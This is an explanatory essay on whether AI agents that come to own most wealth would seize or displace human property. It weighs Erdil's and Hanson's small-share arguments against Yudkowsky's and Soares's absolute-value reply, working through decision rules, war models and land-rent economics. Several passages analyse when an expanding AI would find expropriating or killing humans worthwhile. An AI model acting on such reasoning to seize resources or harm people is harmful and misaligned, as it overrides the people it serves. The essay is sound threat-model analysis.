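# Does a Small Share of Wealth Protect Human Property from Seizure by AI Agents?

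## The argument, the reply and what humans would hold

Advanced AI systems may one day do nearly all the work in an economy and come to own most of what it produces, leaving humans with a small fraction of all wealth. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether that fraction would be safe. Some argue that its small size would protect it, because agents who already have almost everything would gain little by taking the rest. Critics answer that land, energy and matter stay useful to an agent that always wants more of them, so whether it seizes human property depends on what it would have to give up to do so.

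### AI agents as owners

The dispute assumes that AIs can own property, which current law does not allow. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, describes a more extreme setting in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), in which AIs have stable aims, earn wages and own stocks, land and bonds. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep buying some human labour, but Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if humans do no useful work and live on income from the land and companies they still own.

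On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, the economist Phil Trammell gave one reason why wealth would collect on the AI side. Take two equally rich investors. One soon reaches a point where more capital is worth little to him, and he starts spending. The other wants to explore the universe and can always use more capital. She saves a larger share of her income, so in the long run she owns most of the wealth. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, applied this to AIs, arguing that firms and agents that grow will become more common. The extreme case is a self-copying space probe that turns each solar system into more probes. An "expanding agent" is an agent of this sort, or a population of them, that can always use more resources. Alex Imas, the other economist in the conversation, objected that human preferences rarely work that way, but he had no answer to the point that a few exceptions might be enough.

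This can happen without anyone seizing property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) gives the example of the industrialists of the Industrial Revolution, who started with much less than the landowning class but earned much higher returns and soon surpassed it in effective wealth. The landowners lost their place mainly because the industrialists' wealth grew faster than theirs.

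The human share (the value of everything humans hold, divided by all wealth) can fall quickly. Suppose, for example, that humans start with 99 units of wealth and AIs with 1, and that human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 30%.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 91% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 434 | 498,000 | 0.09% |

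After fifty years humans are more than four times as rich as at the start but own less than a thousandth of all wealth. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 26%. If AIs began with half of all wealth instead of a hundredth, the same decline would come only about twenty years sooner, so the starting split matters less than one might expect. The result depends heavily on the growth rate, and the arithmetic doesn't show that a real economy could grow 30% a year for fifty years, which would multiply wealth roughly 500,000 times.

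### What humans hold and how they could lose it

The dispute concerns human holdings in a broad sense, meaning everything humans own or occupy. These include shares and pensions, but also the ground under a house, the sunlight on a field and the matter in a human body. Some of these have no legal owner.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes human disempowerment as "peaceful" when humans lose relative wealth and influence but keep their rights and coexist with AIs. The essay does not count it as peaceful if AIs steal humanity's wealth or heat the atmosphere until humans die. Such theft is a form of seizure, which means taking holdings without the owner's consent or full payment, whether by force, tax, dilution or a change in the law. Lethal heating is displacement, which makes holdings useless to their owners without transferring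 title.

| Holding | Seizure | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, bonds, pensions | New shares for insiders, default, a special tax | Moving the business to a new firm in which the old shareholders own nothing |
| Land and buildings | Eviction, or a land tax beyond the owner's means | Heat, flooding, loss of water |
| Energy flows | Taking over power stations and grids | Collectors in space that block sunlight |
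| Matter, including bodies | Mining without consent, killing | Poisoning the air or the soil |

Blocking sunlight is the purest case of displacement. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers AIs that surround the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth would receive only infrared waste heat unless the AIs left a gap for sunlight to reach it. That gap would cover about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. Without it, crops would fail even though farmers still owned their land.

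Seizing shares takes different methods from seizing land. A share is a claim on how other people and institutions will behave, so whoever controls the company or the law can take away its value without going near the owner. Suppose a family holds 10 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the board issues 900 million new shares to AI agents for nothing. The family keeps its shares, but its stake drops from 10% to 1%. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay sceptical that property rights would outlast the arrival of superintelligence, describes such rights as "entries in government databases". That description fits shares well but only partly fits land, because a new entry in the land register changes whom the police will help but does not move the people who live there. Someone still has to remove them and keep them out, or make the place unliveable.

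The taker also gains different things from seizing land and cancelling shares. A hectare of land comes with space, minerals and sunlight. Cancelling a share creates no new matter or energy. The factories stay where they are, and AIs may already run them. But the taker gains control of the human shareholders' votes, and whatever goods and power they would have bought with their dividends. A figure for the human share of wealth adds up both kinds of holding at market prices, so it is a poor guide to how much of the total an AI would have to take by physical means.

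### The small-share argument

Set out in steps, the small-share argument runs:

1. The human share will be small.
2. Because the human share is small, an AI agent would gain little by seizing human holdings.
3. Seizure has real costs, such as resistance, legal upheaval and damage to trade.
4. An agent seizes holdings only when it expects to gain more than it pays.
5. So AI agents will leave human holdings alone.

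There is a gap between steps 2 and 4. In step 2, "little" most naturally means little compared with all wealth, while step 4 compares the gain with the cost. A small share can still be a large amount. In year 50 of the example, human holdings are 0.09% of all wealth, but they are more than four times everything that humans and AIs together owned at the start. The conclusion follows only if step 2 means that the gain is smaller than the costs in step 3, and a small share does not establish that.

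Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that AIs would have little reason to seize human property. He expects AIs to start as a small part of the workforce and to grow, within existing norms and rules, until they do most of the work. He grants that they would probably be better off if they could take what makes humans comfortable. But he argues that undermining the rules has a downside, and that the benefit "will be fairly small" for agents who already receive almost all the income in the economy. He compares this to the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala or Sentinel Island but doesn't because it would gain little.

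Erdil thinks AIs that somehow coordinated on a takeover could probably succeed. He puts more weight on the apparently benign preferences of today's AIs than on any other consideration. Patel pressed him with the example of the East India Company, which could have kept trading in India but conquered it instead.

Several better-known writers reach a similar conclusion without using the small-share argument. The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, wrote that AIs "will have the entire universe in which to expand" and that they will leave the Earth and never look back, much as most humans left the East African Rift Valley. He also expected AIs to be non-violent, with the temperament of scientists. His argument that Earth is not worth taking when so much lies elsewhere is hard to reconcile with his own remark that AIs may take the Moon or Mars apart. In a speech reported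 in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber starts from the same physical fact, that most resources are in space, and notes that Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

The economist Robin Hanson hopes that shared institutions would help protect humans. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", computer emulations of human brains that run much faster than the originals. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that biological humans will end up as the "retirees" of the em economy. Ems might hesitate to rob or kill humans if both groups depend on the same or closely linked courts, markets and governments, and if many ems keep personal ties to humans. This argument cannot depend on humans owning only a small share of wealth, since Hanson thinks they could own most of the em world for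 a while. In a later reply to a reviewer, he again described a peaceful relation like that between retirees and everyone else today.

Caplan objected that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. Hanson answered that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee. He expects the age of em to last perhaps a year or two and says he can tell little about what follows. The 40% figure assumes that each generation decides afresh whether to expropriate humanity, and institutions that pass down a habit of respecting property would lower it.

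In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel has since made an argument closely related to Hanson's, comparing AIs to working taxpayers and humans to senior citizens. An American with a six-figure salary gives roughly a fifth of it to the old because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. A fifth is not a small share, however, and Patel adds that workers might well leave if the rate were 99%. Assadi argues instead, in *The case for AI property rights*, that robbing humans would destroy other owners' trust that their own property is safe.

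Shared institutions protect humans only if humans remain part of them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accepts that AIs might enforce property law among themselves but points out that they could still exclude humans from it, as humans excluded the dodo from theirs.

### The absolute-value reply

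The absolute-value reply can take the same form:

1. Human holdings contain land, energy and matter that AI agents can use.
2. An expanding agent can always use more, so these resources add to what it can achieve however much it already has.
3. An agent weighs what the holdings would add against what they would cost to take.
4. So an expanding agent will seize human holdings whenever the addition is worth more than the cost, and a small human share does not prevent this.

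Anyone who accepts this rejects step 2 of the small-share argument, the inference that because the human share is small, the gain from seizing it is too small to matter. They can still accept the other steps. The human share may well be tiny, seizure may well have costs, and agents on both accounts weigh gains against costs. The remaining dispute is over how large those gains and costs are.

The best-known version of the reply comes from Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though he aims it at claims like Tipler's. Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System gives AIs no reason to leave a gap in the Dyson sphere. They would lose only 4.5 parts in ten billion of their income, but they would accept even that loss only if they cared about something on Earth, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault does not give a stranger $77 merely because he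 can afford it. This is a good reply to the argument from abundance. It bears less directly on Erdil's argument, because in the sunlight example the builders have to give something up to spare Earth, and displacing humans takes no extra effort. Evicting people who fight back would take effort, and tearing up laws that AIs themselves rely on would harm the AIs too.

In their formal model of the reply, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares account for what agents must give up to take resources. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises their work, the model predicts that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than taking the resources by force or other means. They will nearly always try to extract resources, even from regions they are indifferent to, if the resources are useful enough to outweigh what they must give up to extract them. Human holdings could therefore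 survive among indifferent agents if the agents had to give up enough to take them.

Whether growing AI wealth makes that more likely depends on the kind of cost. Clearing a city does not necessarily become more expensive as the taker gets richer, and better technology may well make it less expensive. The cost Erdil has in mind is damage to the rules under which AIs earn nearly all their income. The more they earn under those rules, the more they could lose from such damage.

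## When relative size enters the decision to seize

A simple rule helps separate costs that stay fixed as the taker grows richer, such as clearing a city, from costs that grow with its wealth, such as a risk of losing everything. The rule is only an illustration with invented numbers, and real AIs might decide differently.

### The rule and its cases

Let V be what the human holdings are worth to the taker, and C the direct cost of taking them, such as machines, energy and legal work. If seizure carries no other risk, the taker gains V − C, so it seizes whenever V is larger than C, regardless of its own wealth, W.

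Now suppose the attempt also brings a small chance, q, of total loss. With probability 1 − q the taker ends up with W + V − C, and with probability q it ends up with nothing. A taker that cares only about its expected wealth then seizes when

(1 − q)(W + V − C) > W

If q is small and the holdings are tiny beside W, this is very nearly

V − C > qW

The left side is the net gain and the right side is the expected loss. For example, let V = 1, C = 0.1 and W = 1,000,000.

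| Risk of total loss (q) | Net gain (V − C) | Expected loss (qW) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | Seize |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.9 | 0.01 | Seize |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 10 | Abstain |

If seizure carries no risk of total loss, it leaves the taker 0.9 units better off whether the taker owns ten units or a trillion. A taker that owns a million units abstains if the risk is 1 in 100,000, because it would be risking all of them to gain one. It breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 1.1 million.

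The direct cost C may also be proportional to the value of the holdings V, perhaps because twice as much land has twice as many people defending it. Without a risk of total loss, the size of the holdings then doesn't affect the decision to seize them. If C is always a tenth of V, the taker makes a net gain of 900 from holdings worth 1,000 and 0.0009 from holdings worth 0.001, so it seizes both. If C is always 1.2 times V, it seizes neither, because each would bring a net loss.

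Holdings can be worth too little to justify the fixed cost of seizing them. If every seizure requires a court case that costs 2, holdings worth 1 are safe. They would be just as safe from a taker who owned only 10 as from a much richer one, so this protection doesn't depend on their share of total wealth. Economic growth weakens it, because human holdings can grow in absolute terms even as the human share falls sharply, and they may eventually be worth more than the court case costs.

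So being small relative to the taker protects humans only when the cost of seizure grows with the taker's total wealth. A risk of total loss is the simplest example, but a guaranteed loss of one part in 100,000 of its wealth would cost our taker the same 10 units.

Assadi illustrates such a cost with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war over it. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking everything from them would undermine trust in property everywhere. If the other states own $150 trillion, a seizure that lowered the value of that property by more than about 0.7% would lose them money. Assadi accepts that a single AI able to defeat humanity on its own would not have this reason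 to refrain, since there would be no other owners to frighten.

### What happens as AIs grow richer

If direct costs are negligible, seizure is profitable when V/W is greater than q. The stake ratio, V/W, is the value of the holdings to a taker divided by that taker's own wealth. This ratio probably falls as AIs grow richer, but q may fall too, because richer AIs may be harder to resist or punish. Whether humans become safer depends on which falls faster.

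In the earlier example, human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 30%. If we treat all the AIs as a single taker, the stake ratio is about 9% in year 30 and 0.09% in year 50. If q stays at 1%, seizure is worthwhile in year 30 but stops being worthwhile around year 40, and the small-share argument holds from then on. But if q is 1% in year 30 and halves every two years, it falls to about 0.001% by year 50, and seizure is still worthwhile. The stake ratio halves about every three years, so growth makes humans safer only if q falls more slowly than that.

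The rule also assumes that leaving humans alone is safe for the AI, which Nate Soares disputes in *But why would the AI kill us?* He thinks killing humans would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. If sparing humans carries its own chance, r, of total loss, the rule becomes

V − C > (q − r)W

Suppose r is 1 in 100,000 and q is 1 in 100 million. With W at a million, the right side is about −10, so the taker would attack even if human holdings were worthless to it. Its great wealth then makes an attack more likely, because it has more to protect.

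Economists have modelled a similar choice between countries. In the model of Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, a war costs each country a fraction c of its own wealth, win or lose, and the winner also takes a fraction g of the loser's wealth. Let T be the target's wealth and W the attacker's. Jackson and Morelli work through three assumptions about how wealth affects the chance of winning. For an attacker whose leader weighs gains and losses as the country as a whole would, the results are:

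| Chance that the attacker loses | When attack pays |
|---|---|
| Always one half | T/W > 1 + 2c/g |
| T/(T + W), the target's share of their joint wealth | Never |
| Zero for the richer country | T/W > c/g |

If the chance of losing is always one half, only a poorer country attacks a richer one. In the second row, the attacker's risk of defeat falls in proportion to the target's relative size. An attacker a million times richer than its target loses about one war in a million, but in that war it loses a fraction g of its own wealth, which is a million times the target's. Its expected gains and losses from conquest cancel out, so on average it loses the cost of fighting.

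In the third row a richer attacker always wins, so q is zero, yet small targets are safe. With c at 1% and g at 50%, war doesn't pay against a country with less than 2% of the attacker's wealth. This protection comes from assuming that war always costs a fixed fraction of the attacker's wealth. That seems reasonable for a war that takes over a whole economy, but much less so for sending a few ships to a small island. If AIs could seize human holdings with a minor expedition, the cost would not grow just because they had become richer.

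### Whose wealth counts

W in the rule is the wealth of whoever decides whether to seize. Suppose human holdings are worth 1 in an AI economy worth a million. If the AI economy acted as one agent, it would tolerate a risk of total loss of no more than about 1 in 1.1 million. But a single AI firm with a wealth of 10 that could take all the human holdings for itself would tolerate a risk of about 8%, because its stake ratio is a tenth, even though the human share of the economy is still about a millionth.

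The firm need not take everything, either. An AI agent worth 0.001 could double its wealth by seizing a farm worth 0.001, even if the farm is a trivial part of the national economy. Small takers have fewer means, so C and q are probably higher for them. A small firm could not conquer the Earth, but it might manage a fraud or lobby for a law that transfers a particular piece of land.

A small agent that seizes property may also leave most of the damage to others. Suppose a firm worth 10 operates in an AI economy worth 1 million. It seizes holdings worth 1, and this lowers the value of everything in that economy by one part in 100,000. The AI economy loses 10, but the firm's share of that loss is only 0.0001, so the firm gains almost 1 while AIs as a group end up worse off. Other AIs then have a reason to stop the firm, but they have to notice the seizure and act.

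Jackson and Morelli model this difference as a leader's political bias, which is the leader's share of the spoils of war divided by the leader's share of the wealth at risk. A ruler who owns 1% of a country's wealth but would keep 10% of the spoils has a bias of 10. If the richer side always wins, this bias lowers the smallest target worth attacking from 2% of the attacker's wealth to 0.2%. The spoils can include personal recognition or power. Bias can also be less than one, for instance when a leader fears losing office after a defeat. Smaller targets are then safer than they would be under a leader with a bias of one.

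For AI agents, the human share of wealth could therefore understate or overstate the incentive to seize. An AI that manages other agents' capital might gain a great deal from a seizure while risking little of its own. Another might lose its position if the seizure failed and keep almost none of the proceeds if it succeeded.

### Diminishing returns and scarce attention

It is tempting to think that human holdings would be safe because one more unit means so little to an agent with a million. Economists often represent diminishing returns by assuming that an agent values the logarithm of its wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same. For an agent with wealth W, gaining V is then worth

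ln(1 + V/W), which is close to V/W when V is small

With V = 1, the gain is worth about 0.001 when W = 1,000 and about 0.000001 when W = 1,000,000. But spending 0.1 also matters a thousand times less to the richer agent, so the gain remains ten times the cost. Whenever V is larger than C, ln(W + V − C) is larger than ln W, and the same holds for any agent that always prefers more wealth to less. This stops being true once the agent is satiated, meaning that more resources are worth nothing to it.

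Diminishing returns do matter once the agent's own wealth is at risk. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that strictly followed this formula would refuse any added chance of total loss, however small. If failure instead leaves the agent with a millionth of its wealth, the logarithm falls by about 13.8, and the break-even risk drops from about 1 in 1.1 million to about 1 in 15 million. The agent then tolerates only about a fourteenth as much risk, which is useful protection for humans, but it doesn't help them against an agent that can seize their holdings safely.

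Rich people ignore small sums, usually because their time is worth more. An AI with limited capacity might ignore human holdings for the same reason. Suppose it can run only a hundred projects at once and has a hundred that each bring in more than the 0.9 it would gain by seizing the holdings. It will leave the holdings alone for now. But if it can add capacity for one more project at a cost of 0.2, C rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and seizing the holdings still brings in 0.7. A billionaire cannot expand their own attention this way, but an AI may be able to by copying itself onto new hardware. The attention needed for a seizure would then be one more direct cost.

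An agent's limited attention protects human property only if the agent cannot build more capacity, perhaps because it cannot get more chips or energy. Even then, the protection lasts only as long as the agent has better projects than seizing that property. If the agent's capacity grows each year, ranking seizure below other projects mostly delays it.

### Arnault's $77

In September 2024, Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compared Earth's sunlight with $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. The fraction behind the comparison comes from simple geometry. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with a radius equal to Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million metres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives

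πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77.

Yudkowsky insists only on a narrow point, that being able to afford a gift is no motive to give it. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. Yudkowsky, who has much less money, could also spend $77 on a Lego set. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things until he went broke, he could buy fewer than three billion of them, so any particular stranger would probably get nothing.

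In the decision rule, V is Earth's sunlight, and Yudkowsky in effect sets both C and q to zero, because a complete sphere blocks Earth's light without extra effort. V − C then exceeds qW however large W becomes.

The comparison leaves out the possible penalty for taking. Arnault does not give strangers $77, but he does not steal $77 from them either. Even if he cared nothing for them, he could be deterred by the prospect of a theft conviction, which could cost him far more. Refusing a gift carries no such penalty. Sunlight is an awkward case because someone has to decide whether blocking it counts as refusing a gift or as taking something that belongs to the people on Earth. If powerful AIs recognised a human right to sunlight and punished violations, q would no longer be zero.

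A very small risk would be enough to deter the sphere's builders from closing the gap. Yudkowsky uses the fraction 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in 2.2 billion, to show how little light they would give up by leaving the gap as a gift, with no motive for doing so. If that light is all they would lose, and completing the sphere added even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, they would do better to leave the gap. An AI facing no such risk would still block the light.

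### Objections to the comparison

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that an attack is not rational just because the attacker would lose little by it. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but would presumably gain even less than the little it would lose. Humans would fight back against an AI, laws and norms would stand in its way, and other agents might come to distrust it for preying on people. The AI would gain atoms for which it had abundant substitutes. Another participant replied that with advanced nanotechnology, an AI would lose approximately nothing by killing humans. The commenter agreed that an AI would then kill them if it gained anything at all, but doubted that the loss would literally be zero.

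But the commenter's estimate of the gain is too low if it counts only the atoms in human bodies. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky said that an AI could colonise the universe slightly earlier if it used up the readily accessible energy on Earth's surface before leaving. V should also include the value of that head start.

Another commenter argued that Arnault refuses the stranger because he could not do the same for everyone. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost him more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, whereas AIs would have to spare only one Earth. A critic answered that humans would not be the only claimants. Older AI models might want a planet too, and humans have not set aside much land for their own evolutionary relatives. Others pointed out that humans already exist and are asking to keep something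 they have, which seems easier to grant than a random wish. That is a good reason to put humans ahead of imaginary claimants if AIs care at all about existing owners, but if they don't, it makes no difference that there is only one Earth.

Arnault does give money away. One participant put his charitable donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of $170 billion and more than a million times the $77. A prediction that such a rich man would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault has done good, but replies that Arnault spends money on his own goals and has no interest in a particular stranger's. The donations show that even slight concern can lead to large gifts when the giver is rich enough. Yudkowsky himself told Bankless that an AI would need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, though Soares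 thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

Another objection is that Yudkowsky greatly overstates the share of its resources that an AI would give up by sparing Earth. An AI able to enclose the Sun could eventually reach other stars, and one commenter estimated that this would reduce the share by a factor of something like 10²⁰. The reduction doesn't affect the decision of an indifferent AI that risks nothing by blocking the light. If blocking the light does put the AI's whole future at risk, the break-even risk falls by the same factor, and the AI should be extraordinarily careful. But such caution makes most sense early on, while a single defeat could still end its expansion. Once its property is spread over many galaxies, it is unlikely to lose everything in a dispute over Earth.

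Another participant noted that a gap in the sphere would not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the collectors would give off infrared heat and some of it would reach Earth on top of the normal sunlight. The AIs would have to direct this heat elsewhere or shield the planet. The participant expected the extra cost to be small, but it would raise the price of sparing Earth somewhat above $77 on Arnault's scale.

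The most speculative objection is that the AI might one day encounter an alien superintelligence, or discover that it lives in a simulation, and be judged by how it treated the civilisation that built it. It could show that it can be trusted by keeping humans alive, which would take few of its resources. Critics compared this to Pascal's wager, since one can just as easily imagine judges with the opposite preferences. The AI would need some reason to think that sparing humans is more likely to save it than to ruin it, but a difference in probability of one in a billion would be enough to justify giving up the sunlight that humans need.

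## Whether the human share would be small

In the earlier example, the human share shrinks because human wealth grows by only 3% a year. That rate is plausible for people who keep their money in bonds or spend most of what they earn, but less plausible for landowners. If an economy full of machines needs land, growth pushes up rents, and landowners may get richer as fast as everyone else without doing anything.

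### How land's share of income changes

In economics, rent is the income that land brings its owner, whether or not there is a tenant. Machines earn income too, but when they earn a lot, firms build more of them and competition brings earnings back down. High rents can last because they don't lead to much more land. Land's share of income is total rent divided by total income. If the number of hectares is fixed, this share stays constant when rent per hectare grows as fast as total income.

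That is what happens in the Cobb-Douglas production function, where land and capital always earn the same shares of income. For example, let output be

Y = K^0.95 × L^0.05

where K is capital and L is land. Land earns 5% of income however much capital there is. If humans own 80% of the land, they receive 4% of all income from it at any size of economy. As long as they don't sell, their share of income cannot fall below 4%.

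Their share of wealth could be higher still, because land prices reflect expected growth in rents. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect rents to grow by 8% a year. They will pay fifty years' rent for land (1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)), but only ten years' net income for a machine whose earnings don't grow. Land that earns 5% of all income then makes up about 21% of wealth, and humans who own 80% of the land hold about 17% of all wealth.

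The Cobb-Douglas case is a borderline one. Economists measure how easily producers can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, lower when capital replaces land poorly and higher when it replaces land well. If land starts with 5% of income and capital then grows n-fold on the same land, the ratio of land's income to capital's income becomes

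(5/95) × n^((1 − σ)/σ)

The table shows the results when capital grows a hundredfold and humans own 80% of the land.

| How well capital replaces land | Total income | Rent per hectare | Land's share of income | Humans' share of income, from land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | × 17 | × 282 | 84% | 67% |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | × 79 | × 79 | 5% | 4% |
| Well (σ = 2) | × 91 | × 10 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
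| Perfectly (σ infinite) | × 95 | × 1 | 0.05% | 0.04% |

So land's share of income can shrink while rents rise. With σ at 2, land's share drops to a tenth of its starting level, but a hectare earns about ten times as much. Even when capital is a perfect substitute for land, a hectare earns the same as it did at the start.

These figures assume that production needs land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models an economy where it doesn't. People have a fixed stock of a basic resource, which they can use directly or turn into automated goods, and they compete for a fixed amount of land to enjoy. Total rent is proportional to the part of the stock that isn't turned into automated goods. If productivity doubles and people want less than twice as many automated goods, making them takes less of the resource, and people use some of what is left over to bid up the price of land.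 If they want more than twice as many, rents fall. This is a good reason to doubt that automation always raises rents, but it applies better to humans bidding for pleasant places to live than to AIs bidding for solar farm sites.

### What the evidence suggests

David Ricardo's chief concern in 1817 was long-run land prices and rents, according to a passage from Thomas Piketty in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital* (2018). Ricardo feared that landlords would take a growing share of income as the population grew. But *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) finds that farmland, timber, fuels and minerals together earn less than 5% of global income, and that this share has shown no trend in fifty years, although the world's population doubled.

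This looks like the Cobb-Douglas case, but other explanations fit too. Capital might be a poor substitute for land, while land-saving inventions keep land's share down. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives the example of skyscrapers, which high land prices encouraged. Eden and Kuruc's figure also leaves out urban land, and including it would raise the figure considerably. They expect the share to stay low partly because they expect the human population to stay near its historical range, so their data are weak evidence about an economy thousands of times larger than today's.

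Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the share of natural resources to stay low, perhaps for a long time, and then to rise towards 100% as solar panels and robot factories fill the world. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives a similar picture of what will be scarce. A shortage of microchips and chip factories may hold back growth at first, but firms can build more. Land, space, minerals and sunlight are in fixed supply, and in the very long run matter and energy may be the only scarce resources.

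### The tension between scarcity and a small share

If land and energy stay scarce, their price rises, and humans who keep theirs do not have a small share of wealth, so a small share cannot be what protects them. If the human share is tiny because capital replaces land so well, one more hectare adds only a little to what an AI can produce, which weakens the motive for seizure but does not remove it.

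Defenders of the small-share argument cannot assume that the human share would be small if land is scarce and humans still own most of it. They can assume this if substitutes for land are plentiful, but they still have to show that AIs would lose more by seizing human property than the little they would gain. Defenders of the absolute-value reply can claim that human land is useful in either case. But if substitutes are plentiful, they cannot claim that it is very valuable, because an AI that can get the same output by building another machine will not value a hectare of human land at more than the price of that machine. The case for expecting seizure then depends on AIs losing very little by seizing the land.

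*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows how easily an argument can move from one of these two worlds to the other. In the paper's model, output depends on physical capital, human thinking and AI. Once AI can do all the thinking, nearly all income goes to physical capital such as computers and robots. In one scenario, autonomous AIs control the income they earn and gradually come to own almost all of this capital, even though the AIs respect human property. The model contains no land, so everything that limits growth is something AIs can build more of. Yet the paper then warns that two economies on a finite planet might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. If these resources are scarce enough to fight over, they should also earn high rents, and humans who own them should not see their share vanish.

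The absolute-value reply requires both scarce resources and a tiny human share, and both are possible if humans own very little of whatever is scarce. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* suggests that high land prices may eventually induce machines to settle beyond Earth. Suppose sunlight becomes the scarce resource and AIs collect all of it except the part that reaches Earth. Humans would then own about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the supply. Their share would be tiny even if sunlight earned all the income in the economy, although each unit of their sunlight would be worth as much as any other. The tension between the two requirements is therefore strongest while the economy is still mostly on Earth, and both can be met once it has spread through the Solar System.

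### Who would own the machines

Many forecasts that seem to predict a tiny human share of wealth are about wages. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of sufficiently advanced automation. If machines can do everything humans can and vastly outnumber them, the machines' owners earn more than human workers do, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

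Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, models an economy where computers can do any job if they have enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, such as arts and hospitality, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and output then grows in step with computing power. Nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to do the same work by computer, so wages stop growing with the economy.

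Labour's share of income therefore cannot exceed the share of human brains in all computing power. Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for the whole economy in the long run. Even at the higher figure for a brain, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI if skill and computing power were the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, wages may fall, because humans have to compete with machines for it. Restrepo argues that wages and rents together would still rise, and he assumes that humans would receive the rents, writing that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". He does not predict that humans will own little computing power. If they owned all of it, they would receive all the income in the economy, whatever happened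 to wages.

Trammell and Patel mainly ask which humans will own the capital. They expect nearly everything to go eventually to people who start out rich, save the most and invest for the long run. Ordinary people are badly placed to join them, because about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and homes make up much of what the rest of the poorer half own. A typical home is of little use to an automated economy. Its value lies mostly in the building and in being close to other people, and the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land prices could therefore soar without making most homeowners much richer.

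In a comment under the essay, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that AIs will probably own the capital, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. He expanded on the earlier comparison with landowners in the Industrial Revolution, arguing that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that owners of the old kinds can't buy a share of everything because much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders can't invest in. He added that AIs would know more than human investors about which firms will succeed. *dos capital*, a long reply to the same essay, argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it because they will earn the best returns.

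How quickly this happens depends on how much of the return on human-owned capital AIs keep. Suppose the economy doubles nineteen times, which makes it about 500,000 times larger, and humans own everything at the start and reinvest whatever they receive. If AIs keep 1% of the return on human-owned capital, perhaps as founders' shares in new firms, and their own capital grows at the full rate, humans still own 91% at the end. If AIs keep 10%, humans own 38%, and if AIs keep half, humans own 0.4%. So the human share does not become tiny over that much growth if AIs keep only a small part of the return. Human spending reduces the human share in the same way, though, and a population that lives on its capital income might well spend half of it.

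### Starting with most of the wealth

The human share of wealth will probably start out large, however small it later becomes. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Bryan Caplan supports his warning about expropriation by pointing out that humans in Hanson's scenario hold most of the wealth, even though ems vastly outnumber them and humans no longer contribute to the economy.

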